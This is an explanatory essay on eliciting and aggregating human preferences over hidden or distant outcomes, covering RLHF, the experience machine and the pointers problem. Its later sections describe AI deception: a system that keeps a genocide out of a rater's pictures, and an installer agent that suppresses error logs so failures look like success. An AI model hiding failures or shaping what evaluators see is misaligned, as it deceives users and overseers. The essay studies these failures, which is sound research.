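# Eliciting and Combining Human Preferences over Distant or Unobservable Outcomes

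## Preferences, outcomes and the ways an outcome can be out of sight

Preference elicitation means finding out which of several outcomes people would rather have, usually by asking them or watching what they choose. Preference aggregation means turning many people's answers into a single ranking or decision. Economists use both to put a value on public goods, governments use them in consultations, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. Both work most easily on things a person can look at side by side, such as two meals or two paragraphs of text. People also apply them to outcomes nobody can look at, such as the state of the oceans in three centuries or what software does once its user stops watching.

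An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including the parts nobody sees. The outcome space is the set of all outcomes that a ranking is supposed to cover. An observation is what a person sees before answering, such as a photograph, a summary or a two-line description. It nearly always shows less than the whole outcome.

### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". This definition excludes judgements that X is good, which make no comparison, and impersonal judgements that X is better than Y, which aren't attributed to any agent.

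Decision theorists usually require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are transitive if a person who finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, also finds C at least as good as A.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because being indifferent between two outcomes satisfies it but having no view does not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on which goals a numerical reward can express, contrasts a person who is equally happy with an apple or a banana with one who cannot compare justice and mercy at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder comparison, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people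 living to sixty. It is far from obvious that a reasonable person must have a ranking of these two outcomes.

The standard defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. A dealer can trade the collector around this cycle indefinitely, taking ten cents each time. But the limits of perception make transitivity hard to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each later cup one grain sweeter. A taster who dislikes sugar can't tell neighbouring cups apart, and so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

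A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Such a function exists if the set of outcomes is finite and the preferences are complete and transitive. When the numbers come from a ranking alone, only their order is meaningful, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Frank Ramsey before them, used lotteries to measure how far apart the outcomes lie on a person's preference scale. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters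 of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature, and her preferences then determine the other values.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 sets out when this works. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two further conditions:

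- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, and those choices determine the utility function except for its scale and zero point. People do not always meet the conditions. In a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. When the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize, which violates Independence.

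Even when a person's preferences meet the theorem's conditions perfectly, the theorem has two limits. It gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two travellers can make identical choices even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The theorem also requires preferences over every lottery on the outcome space. It converts those preferences into numbers but cannot supply missing ones, so a traveller's answers about three cities do not yield a utility for a fourth, such as Dakar.

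### Pairwise comparisons and RLHF

The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* points out that people will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would bring them. They can, however, say whether they would prefer a banana to an apple. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two options is better that doesn't specify by how much.

Real answers wobble. The same person may choose differently on different days, and two people may choose differently on the same day. The Bradley-Terry model turns this wobble into information about distance. It assigns each option a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores *a* and *b*:

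P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If one summary of a news article has a score of 2 and another has a score of 1, the difference is 1, so the model predicts that people choose the first about 73% of the time. They should choose the first over a third summary with a score of 0 about 88% of the time. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same predictions, so here too the zero point is arbitrary. In practice, analysts start with people's choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable.

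Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the formula to AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number. The fitting penalty for each pair is −ln P(chosen over rejected). It is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point lower. In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without anyone having to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

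Lambert cautions that the chosen answer in a pair is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. He also cautions that the reward model is a proxy for what people want, so a language model that optimises it too hard can score well but serve people badly. RLHF is also only one stage of training. Where a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers can train against the check instead of rankings, so human comparisons matter most for qualities that no program can check.

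### Four ways to be out of reach

An outcome can be out of sight because it is distant in time or space. Suppose a town votes on whether to accept a store of nuclear waste whose containers might leak in the year 5000. The voters understand both outcomes, and most would say at once that a leak is worse. But they won't be alive to learn whether the containers leaked, so they can never revise their view based on what happened. Distance in space can have the same effect when the results fall on people whom the voters never meet or hear from.

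*Concealment.* A daughter tours two nursing homes to choose one for her father. Both have clean rooms and friendly staff. In one of them, the night shift sedates the residents to keep them quiet. She would care about this more than about anything she saw, and would need no explanation of why it matters, but she cannot learn it from the tours. (Philosophers dispute whether people's values mostly concern such latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly.) Formal definitions of a goal can have the same limitation. Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does. Two homes with identical tours produce identical histories, so these preferences cannot rank one home above the other. The paper then assigns the preferences to a designer with a separate stream of observations, which helps only to the extent that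 the designer sees more than the agent.

An outcome can be too large for a person to examine in full. An engineer comparing two programs of a million lines each could read and understand any given line, but at ten seconds a line, reading just one program would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. She will instead rank samples, test results and summaries. A related difficulty is that there are too many possible outcomes for anyone to rank them all one by one.

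An outcome can be out of sight because a person lacks the concepts to understand it. A well-read Londoner of 1700 could not say whether she would rather live in a world with a thinner ozone layer or one with more antibiotic resistance, and better eyesight or more time would not help. Somebody could explain that the first world would have more sunburn and blindness and the second more deaths from fever. That would be useful, but the person explaining would have decided which parts of each outcome to pass on. The same problem could arise with an AI system whose world-model, the set of things and relations it uses to represent the world, contains items for which people have no words.

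The same outcome can be out of sight in more than one of these ways. For example, someone can hide something in a program that is already too large to read. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An inspector who visits at night solves the daughter's problem, and a team of readers who divide up the code may solve the engineer's. Inspection doesn't help the Londoner. She needs an education, which may change what she wants as well as what she knows. The only remedy available to the town before the vote is a forecast that the voters trust.

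### Three questions that look like one

Suppose 1,000 people compare two outcomes and 500 choose each. A Bradley-Terry model gives the outcomes equal scores, but the even split could have arisen in at least three ways. People may have had no preference and picked at random because they had to answer. They may all have strongly wanted the same outcome but guessed because the descriptions didn't show which was which. Or half may have firmly wanted one outcome and half the other. So it helps to ask separately whether people have a preference between the outcomes, whether their answers reveal it, and whether many people's answers can be combined into a ranking worth acting on.

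Whether a preference exists depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences only as patterns in choice. On that view, preferences are automatically complete wherever somebody has to choose, and it is hard to see what a preference could be where nobody ever will. Others treat preferences as states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports their argument that people prefer some lottery prizes, and even some versions of Paradise, to others, although nobody gets to choose among these. The second view seems closer to how people, such as the town's voters, talk about distant outcomes.

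It leaves room for gaps, however, which the same entry sorts by how they might close. Some close in exactly one way once the person learns more or thinks harder. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. A few may never close. For example, a person may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Some psychologists also hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked, influenced by the wording and the setting. If that is right, the Londoner could sincerely answer the translated question without having had any preference before she heard it.

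People's choices may not reveal their preferences, because choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. The daughter picks the nursing home with the better garden without knowing that it sedates its residents. An observer who inferred her values from this choice would wrongly conclude that she cares more about the garden than about how her father spends his nights. Even when people are fully informed, their choices can depend on which other options are available. For example, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes it if there is also an orange.

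Combining preferences can fail even if every individual answer is sincere and well informed. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 60 always choose A and 40 always choose B, while in another group of 100, every person wavers and chooses A six times in ten. A is chosen 60% of the time in both groups, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives the same score difference, about 0.41. Yet acting on A would disappoint 40 people in the first group and almost nobody in the second. Knowing each person's utilities would not resolve this without a further assumption, because different people's utilities have no common unit.

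### Why AI raises the stakes

A reward model returns a number for any text it receives, including text unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on. Suppose developers train one on raters' judgements of short programs they could read, then use it to score programs of a million lines. The scores look the same for both, even though the raters judged only short programs. The third step of RLHF then trains the system towards whatever scores highest.

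Some proposals would go well beyond today's reward models. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour that captures what people care about, so that an AI system maximising it could make the world better than people could on their own. Such a system could surpass people, which a system that only imitates them cannot do, but it would probably bring about outcomes that nobody has faced before. One practical danger the essay lists is that the learned function may become invalid when circumstances change in this way.

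The essay sets that danger aside by assuming unlimited data. Researchers could put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of a life leading up to it, and watch what they do. A reader objected in the comments that someone with a different past is a different person with different values, so even this experiment would not yield one complete and consistent utility function. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to expect the search for a true human utility function to fail.

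## Philosophical arguments on whether a ranking can cover what nobody observes

A ranking of outcomes needs to cover hidden facts only if people care about them. A woman who wanted only pleasant experiences for herself would experience everything that mattered to her, and she could rank any two lives by how they would feel. The best-known argument that people care about more than their own pleasant experiences is a thought experiment.

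### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, she plugs in for life and forgets that she did. Everyone else can plug in too, so she need not stay behind to help them. Most readers say they would refuse. Nozick took this as a sign that people care about more than how life feels from the inside. Philosophers came to treat the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

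The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison. He attributes these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. On this account, people who refuse to enter the machine and people who refuse to leave it are both just keeping the life they have. He argues similarly in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

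The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 13% with the 84% who preferred reality when Dan Weijers tested Nozick's original scenario. But for the students in the 13% group, reality was a prison, and they may simply have disliked prison. Weijers points out in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that the figure comes from only 3 people out of 24, and that De Brigard never gave his own participants Nozick's original scenario. The other two groups make a fairer comparison. About half of them chose reality, even though this meant giving up the only life they could remember, and status quo bias alone would have kept them in the machine. Those who stayed may have had a better reason than inertia, since unplugging could mean losing everyone they knew.

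Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. He asked first-year students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% said Boris should choose the machine, whereas only 16% would plug into Nozick's. An earlier pair of Weijers's scenarios gives a rough idea of how much of this gap comes from the status quo. In those, 60% (75 of 124) recommended the machine when the stranger had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% (45 of 93) when he hadn't. The difference of about 12 percentage points is at the edge of statistical significance. The bias looks real, but it probably explains only part of the gap.

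In Weijers's scenario the machine also offers a much more enjoyable life, so someone could value reality and still think Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

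The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland offered no "equally good" option. This seems too harsh. Participants explained their choices in writing, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that participants in Rowland's version give up nothing by choosing reality. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it, just as anyone would take a free lottery ticket. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers's result suggests that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

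If people give even some weight to a hidden fact, they can rank two lives differently when both feel the same from the inside. But all of these experimenters told their participants which life was real, so the fact was hidden only from Boris. The experiments show that people can take account of a fact that the person living the life will never observe, provided that someone describes it to them. They don't show that people could rank the two lives if they saw only what Boris sees.

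### The stranger on the train

The experience machine concerns facts about a person's own life, but many hidden outcomes happen to somebody else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. If a person's life goes better whenever one of his desires is fulfilled, the cure is good for Parfit. He finds this implausible, and most readers agree.

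Parfit concludes that the cure fulfilled a real desire but did not make life go better for the person who had it. He suggests that only desires about one's own life affect one's welfare, and he tests this with the case of an exile who can never hear from his children again. On this view, if an avalanche kills one of them, that is not bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live. But if he worked hard to be a good parent and the education he chose leaves one child unemployable, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his life. Parfit thinks this is bad for him even if he never learns of it, and even if it happens after his death. So even under this restricted theory, unobserved events can affect a person's welfare.

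It is hard to separate desires about one's own life from remote desires. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives the example of a sports fan. Her desire for her team to win is not about her own life, yet a victory seems good for her. He says that no solution to the problem of remote desires has won general acceptance. Philosophers are still proposing new ones, such as Barrett's (2025) in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*.

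The dispute matters to anyone who combines people's preferences. If a health service counted every desire equally, a patient who had won the sympathy of a thousand travellers would have a stronger claim to treatment than an equally sick patient who had met nobody. Counting only welfare would remove this unfairness, but it would also exclude most of the preferences that the townspeople in the nuclear waste vote have about a leak in the year 5000. Their votes would then matter mainly as a guess about what is good for the people living there then, and the town might find a better way to make that guess.

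### The pointers problem

People have preferences about things they never observe, and in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) John Wentworth asks how an AI system could learn them. Suppose a system shows a woman pictures of two possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. The system hasn't learned that this matters, so the pictures don't draw attention to it, and she ranks the two worlds about equally. When pictures of other worlds do show the killings, perhaps in a photograph of a news broadcast, she ranks those worlds low. The system may then infer that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

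Suppose, for example, that her utility is 1 if there is no genocide and 0 if there is one. She thinks that 1 world in 100 contains a genocide, and that the pictures would reveal only 1 genocide in 20. If the pictures look peaceful, the chance of a hidden genocide is (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99), or just under 1%, so she expects a utility of about 0.99. If the pictures show mass graves, she expects 0. A system that aims to raise her estimate can take it from 0 to 0.99 either by preventing the genocide or by keeping the graves out of the pictures, and the second may be much easier.

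The system should therefore aim at her actual utility rather than her estimate of it. Wentworth's essay explains this by modeling a person as an ideal reasoner. She has a world-model of variables linked by cause and effect, and she chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | action], where X stands for all the variables in the model. She observes almost none of these variables. Her eyes receive light, from which she infers trees, cars and other people. Her utility function takes these latent variables as inputs. For example, she wants her friend to be happy, and would not be satisfied if the friend only had a fixed smile.

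She never works out some of the inputs. Suppose her utility is the sum of her neighbour's happiness, the happiness of a man in Mumbai whom she will never meet, and billions of similar terms. If a decision affects only her neighbour, she can compare her options using the first term and ignore the rest. This lets a person with a small brain have preferences about a very large world. It also means that someone who watched her make such choices for her whole life could not tell how much she cares about the man in Mumbai, even if she never made a mistake.

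Hindsight doesn't always help either. Wentworth imagines a customer paying to have their name engraved on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. The customer would be upset to learn that the engraver had left the name off, but might never find out.

Other inputs may refer to nothing. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Her preference makes sense within her world-model, but no fact about the world could satisfy or frustrate it. An AI system that reasons with her world-model will make false predictions wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the things she cares about. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's world-model correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

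The genocide and the ghosts illustrate different difficulties. The genocide is a definite fact that an investigator could uncover. The essay notes that the woman's estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value. For the ghosts there is nothing to uncover, but few public decisions depend on them. The troubling cases lie between the two. For example, a critic of a related proposal values happy experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. More pictures or physical evidence wouldn't help him until he settled what his own concept applies to.

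### Ranking actions instead of pictures

If the system asked the person to rank its possible actions instead of pictures, it would gain nothing from making a picture look better. This would work for a perfect reasoner with unlimited time and an accurate world-model. Anyone else would run into trouble, because E[u(X) | action] is still an expectation within her own model. She can't trace all the effects of a complicated action, and her beliefs about the effects she does trace may be false. The action may also have no place in her world-model, as in Wentworth's example of presenting genetic engineering to a premodern thinker.

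Having the system explain what each action would lead to brings back the problem of the Londoner of 1700, because the system decides what to pass on. A description can omit a genocide as easily as a photograph can. Asking about actions helps when the person understands the action better than its results. For example, most people can say they don't want a system to tamper with news reports without imagining every world in which it does.

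A reader of the essay objected on different grounds that an advanced AI system will understand very well what people mean by their words, so people need only describe what they want in English to find the right variable in its world-model. Current language models use ordinary concepts competently, which lends this some support. Wentworth replied that a system can know what someone means and still not aim at it. Suppose developers train a system to get a person to press a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed it. The first reader said this was a separate problem, one of motivation. That seems right, and it narrows the pointers problem to concepts that people cannot put into words or that a more advanced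 world-model would divide up differently. A second reader thought such differences might be common, since physicists of different periods have used the word "gravity" for quite different things.

### Three replies

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the problem's name, doubts that anyone should impose a general method for translating between world-models, because people also have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Demski would have the system use a person's prior (her beliefs before seeing the evidence) as well as her utility function. If an AI system believes the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who doesn't share this belief has good reason to fear its plans, even if it knows her values perfectly. If she does trust the system's way of learning about the world, a system that started from her prior would come to trust it too, so using her prior loses nothing.

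A reader objected strongly when Demski suggested something similar before, because people's actual beliefs are often terrible. Demski's answer is to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection. This would also cover ghosts, since people have long experience of finding out that something they cared about does not exist, and they have views about how to handle this well. It is a sensible aim for a system that can go back and ask people, but as a definition of what a system should maximise, it replaces one unobserved thing with another, because nobody has seen what a person would endorse after thinking for as long as she liked. She might also reach different conclusions if she read the same books in a different order.

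Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that a person has many hypotheses about the world, rather than a single fixed world-model, and learns which of them are true. Kosoy proposes that the person's values belong to a coarse model that all of the hypotheses share. Suppose the coarse model contains only two states of a village, healthy and sick. One hypothesis attributes sickness to bad air and another to germs. The germ hypothesis has thousands of detailed states, but each of them counts as healthy or sick. If f(s) is the coarse state to which a detailed state s belongs, then the utility of s is the utility of f(s). The villagers can give up the bad-air hypothesis and their values will still apply. The coarse model has to leave open how sickness spreads, so Kosoy lets it allow a range of probabilities for what happens next.

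This is the most precise of the replies, and it shows that someone can hold a preference about latent variables without knowing the right theory of the world. It also raises the puzzle of how an AI system could do better than a person if it has the same hypotheses as her and she already acts almost as well as those hypotheses allow. Kosoy answers that the system has different senses and tools, including a computer on which it can explore hypotheses that she could not.

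This approach has two drawbacks. First, the coarse model never changes, so any two outcomes that look alike in it must always get the same utility. If a villager later learned to care about something that the categories "healthy" and "sick" don't capture, the formula could not represent it. Second, Kosoy leaves open how much a system can learn when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, which often happens with hidden outcomes. A formal model of partial observation makes this difficulty precise.

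Wentworth hopes that many concepts refer to real patterns. Examining one tree tells an observer a lot about other trees. An alien with a completely different world-model could notice this too, because the pattern helps anyone make predictions. If most of the things people care about are like trees, a system could find them in its own world-model and report an error for the exceptions, such as ghosts. Wentworth expects relatively few exceptions.

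This is plausible for trees and people, but less so for the concepts people use to evaluate things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses concepts such as helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything already known in its field. An alien could learn to predict how people use these words, but it might have no reason of its own to group things this way.

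### When the world-model changes, or the person does

Peter de Blanc had earlier described a single-agent version of the pointers problem. The agent has goals stated in terms of one world-model and then switches to a better model, in which those terms may not appear. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. People go through mild ones whenever science overturns something they believed.

Parfit argues that most people falsely believe there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether they still exist. He thinks the word "I" still refers to something despite this mistake, because persons are fairly similar to what people took them to be. "Zeus" refers to nothing because the weather is too unlike a god. This suggests that when someone's world-model changes, a preference carries over if the new model contains something similar enough to the preference's old object. But what counts as similar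 enough is a matter of judgement, and a preference can change even when the word still refers. Parfit accepted that persons exist and still concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than being the same person.

The person doing the ranking may change as well. Stuart Armstrong, who has tried to work out how an AI system could build a utility function from people's scattered preferences, considers what someone wants for a situation far from her own. For example, a system might need to determine what a rich woman would want if she were poor. It could use the preference she would have if she were poor, or her present judgement of what she would want. If that judgement rests on false beliefs about poverty, the system should correct it.

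She does not now have the preference she would have if she were poor, and she may never have it. That preference may depend on how she became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each leave her with different views. If the system can influence how she becomes poor, it can influence the preferences it is later supposed to satisfy. Using her present judgement avoids this danger, but if she does become poor, she may be bound by what she decided when she was richer and knew less.

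Parfit describes a similar problem in judging welfare, where not regretting a choice doesn't show that it was the better one. In his example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. If he had gone to the party, he might not have regretted that either, and the same reasoning would then favor the party. He concludes that we have to consider the preferences he would have had in each case and how strong they would have been.

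Heathwood tests this conclusion with an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, career and friends, none of which appeals to you, and a pill that will gradually make you want them all. If you accepted, more of your desires would be fulfilled than in your present life. Heathwood accepts that you would be better off, but he would refuse the offer himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational. Judging by present desires also gives strange results. It implies that someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would be better off with her usual dull dinner, even if she would love the new food once she tasted it.

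The billionaire's offer shows a problem with judging each future by the preferences of the people in it. An AI system could score well by choosing a future in which people are easy to please. Armstrong suggests avoiding situations where the answer is unclear, such as a future populated by imperfect computer copies of present-day people. If there is a chance that the copying has lost everything valuable about human life, it may be best to avoid that future rather than work out what people's preferences about it are. This doesn't rule out every distant future, since a world with spaceships and present-day morality raises no special difficulty, unlike a world with voluntary slaves.

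This caution makes sense as a rule for a powerful system that might be wrong. It works less well over long periods, because somebody has to choose among the available futures, and a thousand years out all of them may be unclear. The rule also favours futures that resemble the present. Some people want that and others don't, so adopting the rule prejudges a dispute that the rankings were supposed to settle. It is also not obvious how to distinguish this caution from the status quo bias that De Brigard found.

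### Whether there is a complete ranking to find

All of these proposals are meant to recover a ranking that is hard to read, but a complete ranking may not exist. Armstrong begins with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He wants to extend these to a comparison of all possible universes. One reader replied that a system which did this would have nothing to check its work against, because people don't have a finished set of preferences that it could get right or wrong. In this reader's view, the system could only model people as they would wish to be modelled.

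Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace some of the gaps to values that have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were tied, a small improvement to one, such as an extra $100, would make it the better option, so if she still can't choose, her ranking has a gap rather than a tie. The paper cites experiments which found that people do have incomplete preferences.

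Some philosophers think that a rational person would have to close these gaps. Johan Gustafsson argues for this with a variation on the money pump. Suppose that a collector can't compare stamp A with stamp B. She holds A, and a dealer offers her B for it. She may accept, since B is not worse. The dealer then offers to take B back and give her A for ten cents. She can't compare B with A-minus-ten-cents either, so she may accept again, which leaves her with her original stamp and ten cents less. But as Elliott Thornley pointed out, she can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she accepted B, so she refuses A-minus-ten-cents. Sami Petersen later showed formally that a rule of this kind keeps people with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps. The rule does require her to remember her past choices, and Gustafsson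 might reply that a rational person should look only at what is still available. Even so, the argument no longer shows that a person with gaps must lose money.

If the gaps are real, a single utility function will misrepresent people by ranking one outcome above another, or treating the two as equal, where people have done neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system would then push people towards particular careers or kinds of society before they had formed a preference among them. One way to record a gap instead is to give each outcome a range of values. The ranges 2 to 5 and 3 to 4 overlap, so neither outcome ranks higher, but an outcome with a range of 6 to 7 ranks above both. A system could in principle also keep a list of people's comparisons between entire histories of the universe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this because the list would be enormous and would give almost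 no guidance on a choice that was not already on it.

The paper's deeper objection is that people's preferences come from more basic values. People evaluate an option in several ways, such as whether it is kind, beautiful or fair, weigh these evaluations against each other if they can, and only then form a preference. A ranking records the preference but not the reasons for it. This matters most for outcomes unlike any that people have ranked before, because a system would need the reasons to know how to extend the ranking. This account would also explain why people sometimes make up answers on the spot when surveys ask about things they will never see. They may have the relevant values but have never had to weigh them against each other.

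Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This helps with hidden outcomes because people don't have to rank them. A patient under anaesthetic can't rank the things her surgeon might do, but before the operation she can read and discuss the standards that surgeons follow. Rules also take far fewer words to describe than outcomes do. But people still have to predict which standards will lead to good results, and someone has to check whether a system is following them, just as a nursing home with a rule against sedating its residents needs an inspector to visit at night.

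## Theorems on what rankings reveal when the ranker sees only part of an outcome

Kosoy left open how much an AI system can learn about a person's values when that person can't tell two possible worlds apart. The question has a precise answer if the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A ranker who sees the whole outcome is a useful starting case.

Suppose each step an AI system takes leaves the world in a state with a reward, a number for how good that state is. An outcome is a sequence of states, and its utility is its return, the sum of the states' rewards. If the learner knows how erratic people's choices are, it can work out the difference between two returns from how often people choose one outcome over the other. For example, if they choose A over B 73% of the time, A's return must be 1 higher than B's, because no other difference gives that percentage. Unlimited comparisons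 of every pair therefore reveal every difference in return. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that this identifies the returns themselves, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the best choice. A system whose rankers see everything can thus learn the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, from comparisons alone.

### A ranker who has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a ranker who sees only an observation of each outcome, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what lies behind it, giving a probability to each outcome that might have produced it. She then ranks observations by their average return under her beliefs:

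apparent value of observation *o* = sum over outcomes *s* of B(*s* given *o*) × G(*s*)

Here G(*s*) is the return of outcome *s*, and B(*s* given *o*) is the probability the ranker assigns to *s* after seeing *o*. Wentworth's woman with the pictures was a ranker of this kind.

Standard RLHF ignores the ranker's guesses about what she can't see and treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns how good each outcome looks to her. The system then learns whatever policy looks best on average. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate averages as the analysis assumes, but they call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

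### Two ways to go wrong

Looks and reality can differ in either direction. The overestimation error of an outcome is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent value, or again zero. Averaging over the outcomes that a policy leads to gives the policy's two errors. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to the truly best policy:

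- Deceptive inflation: the system's policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy, and looks better.
- Overjustification: the system's policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy, and is truly worse.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and causes more overestimation, with or without any intent to deceive. In overjustification, the ranker ends up better informed, but the policy may give up too much to inform them. In the paper's example, a PhD student spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

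Their main theorem covers cases where standard RLHF, with unlimited comparisons, produces a policy that is not truly the best, and where the best policy doesn't look best. In such cases, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is truly worse, so the left-hand side is larger for the learned policy. The right-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result quantitatively: the errors must shift in the learned policy's favour by at least as much as it loses in true value.

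The theorem describes what a failure must look like, but it doesn't imply that every partly hidden outcome leads to one. A policy can look better than it is and still be the best available. A policy the ranker underrates can also be a poor choice, because the best action looks like a terrible one.

### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an AI system that installs software on a user's computer. The ranker sees only the log. The system can skip the installation, try it with error messages visible, or try it with a command that suppresses them, so that the log shows no error if the installation fails.

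Suppose that skipping is worth 0, success is worth 6 and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −7, because it also leaves the user with a false impression. An attempt succeeds half the time. Trying openly is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, and trying while hiding failures is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−7) = −0.5, so the system should try openly.

An empty log could mean that the system skipped the job or that it hid a failure. If the ranker thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is *p*, she values an empty log at −7*p*. Hiding failures produces a success message half the time and an empty log otherwise, so she values it at 3 − 3.5*p*.

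| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Apparent value if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the job | 0 | −7*p* | −2.8 |
| Try openly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, hiding failures | −0.5 | 3 − 3.5*p* | 1.6 |

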